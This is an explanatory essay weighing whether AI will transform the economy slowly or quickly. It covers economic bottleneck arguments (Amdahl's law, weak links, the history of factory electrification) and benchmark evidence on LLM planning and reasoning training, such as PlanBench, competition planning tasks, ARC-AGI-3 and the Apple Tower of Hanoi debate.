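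Law and politics can also slow AI down. The technology to replace London Underground drivers, at least partly, had existed for decades, yet the drivers still earned close to twice the national median. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up more than a third of American output, and all of them are heavily regulated and involve complex physical processes. Ramani and Wang argue that people already know how to overcome many of the limits on growth in such sectors but don't do it, so more intelligence would not obviously help.

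AI can even add to the work. Ramani and Wang quote Callum Williams's example in which a resident uses GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page objection to a building plan in five minutes, and someone then has to answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in legal services and scientific research, where competitors use their productivity gains against one another and society benefits little.

Ramani and Wang also think that people value some services because a person provides them. If so, those services would make up a growing share of the economy as everything else got cheaper, and their slow productivity growth would slow productivity growth overall.

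Only the legal barriers and the preference for human service support the strong version of the bottleneck thesis, since better AI could acquire tacit knowledge and control better robots. Even these two apply to only part of the economy, and voters can repeal laws.

Ramani and Wang say that the hurdles are more formidable together because AI must clear all of them. If there were five, and AI had an independent 80% chance of clearing each within a decade, its chance of clearing all five would be 33%. This calculation overstates the difficulty if one advance could help clear several hurdles. A robot that learned quickly from experience, for example, would help with both physical work and tacit knowledge.

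### How factories adopted electricity

The historical evidence for a long delay comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David answered that something similar had happened with the dynamo, which generates electric current.

Businesses began to use the dynamo systematically in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity still supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919. By 1929 it supplied nearly 80%.

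Productivity growth followed the same timing. For about three decades before the 1920s, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so most factories must have shared the cause.

Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity, which became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. Many owners also had serviceable factories built for steam or water power, and replacing them was not profitable. They often added electric motors to the old system of shafts and belts, with one motor driving a whole group of machines.

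The larger gains came when firms built new factories and gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repairs in one department no longer stopped the others.

David and Wright think the technology alone does not explain the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, relative to other prices. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new plants. High investment during the 1920s also helped pay for the plants.

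In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) concluded that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, organisations, laws and habits, and that putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He added that nothing guarantees a good result.

Steam followed a similar pattern. An IMF (2025) article recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's nineteenth-century gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first too small a part of the economy to matter. These histories support a lag of decades, but they cannot show that the lag would stay the same as AI becomes more capable, because neither steam engines nor dynamos could redesign a factory.

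### The arithmetic of weak links

Economists have a more exact account of why progress on many tasks may do little for the economy as a whole. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in a 2019 paper. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation and showed that growth could depend on essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

The simplest version concerns time. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor of *k*. If the whole job used to take one hour, the untouched part still takes 1 − *s* hours and the rest now takes *s*/*k*. The whole job therefore speeds up by

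1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 0.2 hours would limit the speedup to a factor of five. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Gain if that share is 10 times faster | Gain if it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
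|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

The other version concerns output and uses the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the two must go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists call them complements when σ is below one, and each is then essential.

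If two equally weighted tasks produce amounts *a* and *b*, total output is

*Y* = (½*a*^*r* + ½*b*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula reduces to 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), the harmonic mean of the two amounts. If both start at 1, output is 1. If *a* rises to 100 and *b* stays at 1, output rises to 200/101, or about 1.98. Output stays below 2 however large *a* becomes.

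Ramani and Wang, writing in The Gradient, imagine an economy that produces essays and buildings, where writing a hundred times as fast only doubles the economy's size. They note that the exact figure depends on what people want to buy as prices and incomes change. They take the idea from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the sectors slowest to improve can hold back the rest.

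It depends on σ above all:

| Elasticity σ | Output when one task becomes 100 times as productive | Output when it becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.9 the weak link still exists, but an economy that grew 512-fold would hardly count as slow.

The doubling also assumes that no one changes jobs. Suppose that half the workers do each task and a machine takes over the first one completely. If those workers all move to the second task, *b* doubles too, and output rises to four times its original level rather than twice. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends partly on how quickly people can retrain and change jobs.

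### Charles Jones's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of automation to American data. In the model, people or machines can perform each task, and firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper option. The switch brings no immediate gain, but the benefit comes afterwards because the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people.

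The economists estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in the private business sector would have grown 87% less since then. Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of overall economic growth to automation.

They then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which is a sign of explosive growth, not a literal forecast. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

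The paper's numbers are uncertain. It describes itself as a preliminary draft, and it identifies the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method it calls "heroic". Its choice of a σ (the elasticity between tasks) well below one is also hard to verify. The paper cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, but in its model the two elasticities are not the same, because firms can respond by automating more.

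In another paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. His case for modest economic growth in the medium term therefore does not depend on a plateau.

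He also argues that, because a chain fails when one link breaks, an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system can do great damage without improving anything else. When the bottleneck thesis rests on weak links, it therefore applies mostly to AI's benefits, and serious harm could arrive sooner.

### Whether the weak links last

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30%, largely because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

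The formulas cannot settle this, because the automated share is an input to them. If that share stays at 80%, the upper limit is five. If it rises to 95%, the limit is 20, and if it reaches 100%, there is no limit. Jones and Tonetti also let the share change. In their simulations, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. They disagree with the optimists about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

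Firms can also redesign a process so that a slow step takes less time or disappears. If AI does 80% of a job instantly and the firm halves the remaining 20%, perhaps by dropping an approval that nobody needs, the maximum speedup rises from fivefold to tenfold. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by defining tasks broadly. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have replaced hand tools with an ox and plough, and then with a tractor guided by satellite.

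When factories electrified, the best ones removed their drive shafts instead of just turning them faster. This required new buildings and a new way of organising work, and it took decades. The possibility of such redesign is a good reason to doubt permanent limits, but a weaker reason to expect rapid change.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the easy redesigns may already have been made. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they say they have repeatedly found that AI speeds up parts of a workflow that were no longer the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made most of the possible improvements there. The remaining bottlenecks had persisted because of regulation or other outside constraints. If this pattern is typical, measuring the share of tasks that AI can do will overstate its effect. But they offer it as a general observation and do not measure how common it is.

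### Software that needs no new wires

AI companies can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people over the internet almost at once, whereas factories couldn't use electricity until power stations and cables had been built. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference. They first dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later wrote that they had been wrong.

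They now compare AI with dial-up internet. In the 1990s people waited for computers to become cheaper, tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and learned gradually while the number of websites grew. Today people have to decide whether to use a new AI capability as soon as they hear of it. The authors think instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn and organisations still have to change.

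David and Wright's dates suggest that the effect could be larger. Cheap central power arrived in America around 1914–17, and the surge in productivity was under way in the 1920s. On this reading, much of the 40-year delay came before the infrastructure was ready, and the reorganisation that followed took closer to 10 or 15 years. Engineers were learning how to use electric motors in the earlier decades, so that time can't simply be subtracted. Still, a technology that starts with its delivery network in place might need less than 40 years.

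Britain's experience partly supports this. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Firms that adopt AI after others have worked out how to use it could benefit in the same way. But Britain's productivity grew much more slowly than America's had in the 1920s, so fast adoption did not guarantee the same gains.

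David (1989), the analogy's main author, warned that it would have many limitations if people took it very literally, and he never claimed that it gave a timetable. He and Wright later added that similar statistics from two periods may be a coincidence, and that the path of computers would depend on decisions nobody had yet made.

The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI, but he gives equal weight to two others that suggest different lessons. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early.

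*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the limits of historical evidence, but the more modest argument still holds, because workplaces and laws can be slow to change even in response to a fundamentally new kind of technology.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

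Their guide comes close to the strong version of the bottleneck thesis. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore do not expect a self-improvement loop to produce superintelligence. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such a loop. If every important limit were external, achieving the loop should not make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

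The Gradient article concedes more openly that growth could accelerate. It predicts that AI will be transformative in the way the internet was, and argues that the same hurdles will slow the automation of AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail. They say their framework is about how technology affects society and does not depend on any specific impact, and that the thesis can seem almost tautological to people who share it. A single surprising event therefore wouldn't refute the framework, but this also makes it hard to test. Only the more definite claim, that transformative effects will take decades, could be proved wrong by a particular date.

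"AI as Normal Technology" calls its view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and says that many of the limits on AI *should* lie outside the systems. A slow transition might therefore mean either that society can't use AI faster or that it has decided not to.

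## Can language models plan? The test results

Much of the case for a plateau depends on the claim that LLMs cannot plan. Researchers can test this directly by writing planning problems in a formal language, so that a program can check whether any proposed plan works without relying on human judgment.

### A planning task and its disguised twin

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in planning research. A robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, holding one block at a time, and can lift only blocks with nothing on top.

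Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, built a benchmark on such puzzles and gave this example. The red block sits on the blue one, the yellow block sits on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four moves are enough:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

GPT-4 answered with six moves, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. Its plan was valid, since every move was legal and the plan reached the goal, but it was not optimal, since a shorter one existed. Most later tests accept any valid plan.

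Researchers write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. In the obfuscated twin, random strings or misleading words replace the names. The action of putting a block down might look like this:

| | Original | Obfuscated twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | put-down X | zorv X |
| **Allowed when** | holding X | kelm X |
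| **Becomes true** | X is on the table, X is clear, the hand is empty | vunt X, prid X, dosh |
| **Becomes false** | holding X | kelm X |

The change makes no difference to a classical planner, but an LLM was trained on a lot of text about blocks, hands and tables. In the original version it could recall similar plans or rely on common sense about objects, and random strings remove most of that help.

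Obfuscation is an imperfect test of reasoning. Strange names also make a problem harder to read, so a lower score might reflect trouble with the notation. A high score might still reflect memory, because a model might recognise a famous puzzle by its structure even after every name has changed.

### From GPT-4 to o1

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 moves. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%.

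A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks. When misleading words replaced the names, no ordinary LLM solved even 5%. Even with a dictionary for translating the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only about 10%. These results strongly supported Kambhampati's view that LLMs retrieve plans rather than work them out.

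The same paper tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, within a week of its release.

| Blocksworld tasks | Number | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five blocks, original names | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same tasks, misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same tasks, random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Six to 20 blocks, original names | 110 | 23.6% |

This was a large jump, since earlier models had solved none of the tasks with random strings. But o1-preview's performance dropped quickly on longer problems, and most of the larger tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 moves.

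The researchers also altered 100 tasks to make them impossible. The model recognised 27 as impossible but wrote a complete plan for another 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### Newer models against the best planners

The most thorough later test is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), updated in May 2026 to include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the three researchers had helped write Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the comparison, so they had little reason to favour the LLMs.

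They took eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that models could not have memorised the answers. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, up to 477, and some plans run to more than 1,000 moves.

Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A validation program then carried out each plan step by step and rejected any that contained an illegal action or missed the goal. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

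| System | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns show how much each model depended on familiar names. Without those names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. However, Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens.

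The models also produced long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729, even though a single illegal action would have made a plan fail. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training for reasoning.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small. With only one attempt per task, chance matters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro actually solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with the original ones. The lead also depends on the choice of domains:

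| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Best of the three planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to marked squares) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
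| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Childsnack and Spanner tasks can be solved by repeating a pattern of actions many times, which suits LLMs. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any LLM did.

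Some of the successes needed little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works but wastes moves. Sokoban has no such simple method, because the player can push boxes but never pull them, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks and did about as badly on Rovers, where the best planner solved more than twice as many.

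### Did the models recognise the disguised puzzles?

Gemini's chains of thought show that it regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, so it might have remembered useful strategies for them. It never named the other four.

Gemini's score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less in the domains it recognised. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini worked from the rules. It is not conclusive, because a chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, and a model could use what it remembers without naming the puzzle.

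### What the result leaves out

Classical planners still need far less computing power than LLMs. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. An LLM also does not guarantee a valid plan. A validator can detect invalid plans, but it cannot ensure that the model will produce a valid one.

Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, where they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did require the shortest plan, and added conditions that the plan had to meet along the way.

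In one of their tasks, an agent has to reach a red ball in a small building. The shortest plan takes four actions, or 14 if a certain door must stay locked and a box must end up in another room. OpenAI's o3 failed by trying to pick up a box it was not facing, and DeepSeek-R1 ignored the condition about the box. Five reasoning models, including GPT-5, did worse as more conditions were added, though the test included no newer models. Doing worse on harder problems does not by itself show that a system cannot plan, since Scorpion Maidu also failed on 126 of the 360 competition tasks.

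These limits matter to anyone choosing a planning tool, but they give less support to the plateau thesis, which holds only if models stop improving at planning. Three successive Gemini models solved 142, 203 and 231 of the disguised tasks.

### Counting the squares in a corridor

In practice, a model can use tools, so it could write a problem in PDDL and let a classical planner solve it. That works only if the model describes the problem correctly.

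*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and ran in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B each made eight attempts at every map.

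Accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors. The researchers attribute this to miscounting. A small chance of error at each square compounds along the corridor, as in LeCun's argument about errors.

Monti and colleagues conclude that there may be a fundamental limit on how far ahead these models can plan. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's valid plans of several hundred steps. The results probably differ because of how the tests present the problem. PDDL gives every location its own name, whereas SokoBench draws a corridor as rows of identical symbols that the model has to count.

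Their experiment with tools supports this explanation. When GPT-5-mini could pass the puzzle to a classical planner, its accuracy improved only modestly. Only seven errors in 320 runs came from faulty PDDL syntax. More often, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned a correct solution to a different puzzle.

The setup was also strict, with a cap of 32,768 tokens and no credit for an answer that was off by one move. The study included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, but not the full model or any of the Gemini models. These limits make it weak evidence about how far ahead the best models can plan, but it does show that some reasoning models could not reliably read a simple map, which would be a serious fault in a robot or a logistics system.

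### Trips and shopping carts

Everyday planning also requires finding out the facts. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models search tools and databases for two kinds of task. In 120 travel tasks, run in both Chinese and English, the model had to produce a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. A museum might be closed that day, or a flight might have too few seats. In 120 shopping tasks, the model had to assemble the best cart within a budget, and a more expensive item sometimes lowered the total by unlocking a coupon.

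The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, counted a task as solved only if everything was right. They allowed up to 400 tool calls per task and averaged the results over four runs.

| Model | Travel tasks fully correct | Shopping tasks fully correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, with reasoning | 22.7% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 18.9% | 44.2% | 31.6% |
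| o3 | 11.3% | 38.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7% | 45.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 0.4% | 8.6% | 4.5% |

Even the best model got almost two-thirds of the trips wrong. Zhang and colleagues read this as a fundamental weakness in combining correct steps into a coherent whole.

However, most of the failure rate is what we would expect when a plan must pass many checks at once. GPT-5.2 passed each of eight groups of feasibility checks 88.5% of the time, on average, and met all of the traveller's personal requirements in 83.3% of cases. If those nine results were independent, it would get everything right 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of the time, slightly less than the 35% it achieved. If all nine rates rose to 95%, the same calculation would give 63%. Such a system is too unreliable to book trips unchecked, but modest gains in reliability could raise its score quickly.

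Scores for OpenAI's successive reasoning models had already risen from 24.9% to 31.6% and then 44.6%. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's average almost tenfold. The table includes only models available by January 2026, so it does not show whether the trend has continued.

### Finding a path and ruling one out

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether planning is one ability or several. It uses ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, 130 for each of eight types. Some ask what will be true after a series of actions, or whether a plan reaches its goal. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

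They fitted statistical models borrowed from educational testing, which estimate a test-taker's abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, and a question required both:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one and a 30% chance on the other answers correctly 27% of the time.

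Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers what actions are allowed and what they change, improved as models grew and wrote longer chains of thought. Performance stayed roughly flat on structural enumeration, which means working out everything that could happen from a given state.

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 93.1% on checking whether a plan reaches its goal and 76.2% on predicting the result of actions when it used a chain of thought. But it scored only 56.9% on judging whether a fact could ever become true, and 6.9% on judging whether an action could ever become possible.

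The researchers then supplied a complete, verified list of the reachable facts, and the model's score rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, the score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

This is compatible with Gemini's success on the competition tasks, because finding a plan takes one path to the goal, while proving that there is none means ruling out every path. It also fits o1-preview's failure to notice most of the impossible tasks. The difference matters in computer security, where an engineer may need to show that no sequence of actions would let an attacker in.

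The flat line may not extend to the strongest systems. The study tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and left out proprietary ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because of cost and because others could not reproduce the results. The competition tasks do not supply the missing evidence, since they give credit only for finding plans and not for recognising an impossible goal. Of the less favourable findings, this one most supports the plateau thesis, because it identifies an ability that did not improve with size or longer reasoning. Researchers would need to test the best current models to see whether the weakness persists.

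### How much do names matter?

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names of actions and conditions with meaningless tokens. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
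| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model always gave an answer, but it made more formatting mistakes and attempted more illegal actions as the names lost their meaning. Only the vocabulary changed, so the structure of the problem cannot explain the drop in performance.

With only 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 52% to 80% with the original names and from 26% to 55% with all the names replaced.

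Debnath and colleagues tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 non-reasoning model, so despite its date the paper describes an older generation of models. Qwen solved about 41% fewer problems when all the names were changed, almost the same proportional drop as DeepSeek-R1's in the competition tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was 6%, on much larger problems. Models did depend on familiar names, but that dependence has shrunk a great deal in at least one family of newer models.

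### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that, unlike planning tasks in PDDL, don't come with the rules or the goal. The system has to try actions, work out what they do, discover what counts as winning and then plan. Earlier versions such as ARC-AGI-2 used static puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the tests, reports that people can solve all of the games.

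The foundation released the test in March 2026 with a paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In the paper's first version, the best score from a leading model was 0.37%, by a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A revision in April put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the same model that narrowly beat the classical planners, so planning well with known rules did not enable it to discover the rules for itself.

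That weakness, which had looked like good evidence for the plateau thesis, did not last. The foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* gives that model a score of 30.16% on 24 July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on 3 September. Some of this rise may have come from training on similar games once developers knew the format, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much reflects a broader gain. However, the foundation tested the models on unpublished games, so they are unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

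On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%, and OpenAI said that it "saturates" the test. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes a model the state of the game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses it for like-for-like comparison. The 99.9% came from the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier events that a model can consult as it plays.

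Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from spring would therefore attribute to the model some gains that came from the software around it. The higher figure is still an achievement by a complete system, which is what customers buy. The 37-point gap also suggests that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of a long game, because better handling of the record removed nearly all of them.

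## Does step-by-step reasoning solve new problems?

Training for reasoning probably explains most of the recent rise in planning scores. For the plateau thesis, it matters whether that training helps models solve unfamiliar problems or only makes them more reliable on familiar ones. Critics raised three main challenges in 2025, and researchers were still testing them in the autumn of 2026.

### How the training works

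Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in reasoning. They then train it on problems whose answers a program can check, so researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In a common version, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives a score of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the rest. The training then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones end up with +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25. The training adjusts the network to make every token of the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token of the wrong ones slightly less likely. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result by a second method, become more common.

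The program grades only the final answer, so a muddled chain of thought that ends in the right number earns the full reward. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because every attempt scores zero, the same as the average. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most widely discussed challenge came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that grow harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless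 their own is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens per answer, and a simulator checked every move.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Ordinary LLMs matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles but did worse on the medium ones. Both failed on the hardest. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

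In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this as support for his long-standing argument that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. He noted that Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with seven disks less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight, although a conventional program had solved the puzzle in 1957. He concluded that LLMs are not a direct route to the kind of AGI that could transform society. He admitted that many people also fail with eight disks, but said people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably.

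### Did the models run out of room?

The most popular objection was that the answers were too long to write down. To move *N* disks, a player has to move the top *N* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take at least 2^*N* − 1 moves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. On that estimate, the final list of moves would need this much space:

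| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the 15-disk solution within the limit, so failure at that size is not evidence about reasoning. But performance collapsed at seven to nine disks, where the final answer would have used less than a tenth of the limit.

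Lawsen accepts this, and suggests that models stopped early anyway. One wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. But Shojaee and colleagues, who later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list, so the output limit does not explain the collapse.

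Errors accumulating at a constant rate per move don't explain the drop either. A model that solved seven disks 75% of the time would solve eight about 56% of the time at the same error rate. Claude's success rate fell almost to zero, so its mistakes must have become much more frequent.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. Marcus added in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that success with code supports his case for combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

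Both replies are reasonable, but the puzzle's fame also makes it a poor test of whether models can solve new problems. A simple rule determines every move in Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps, but failed while carrying it out.

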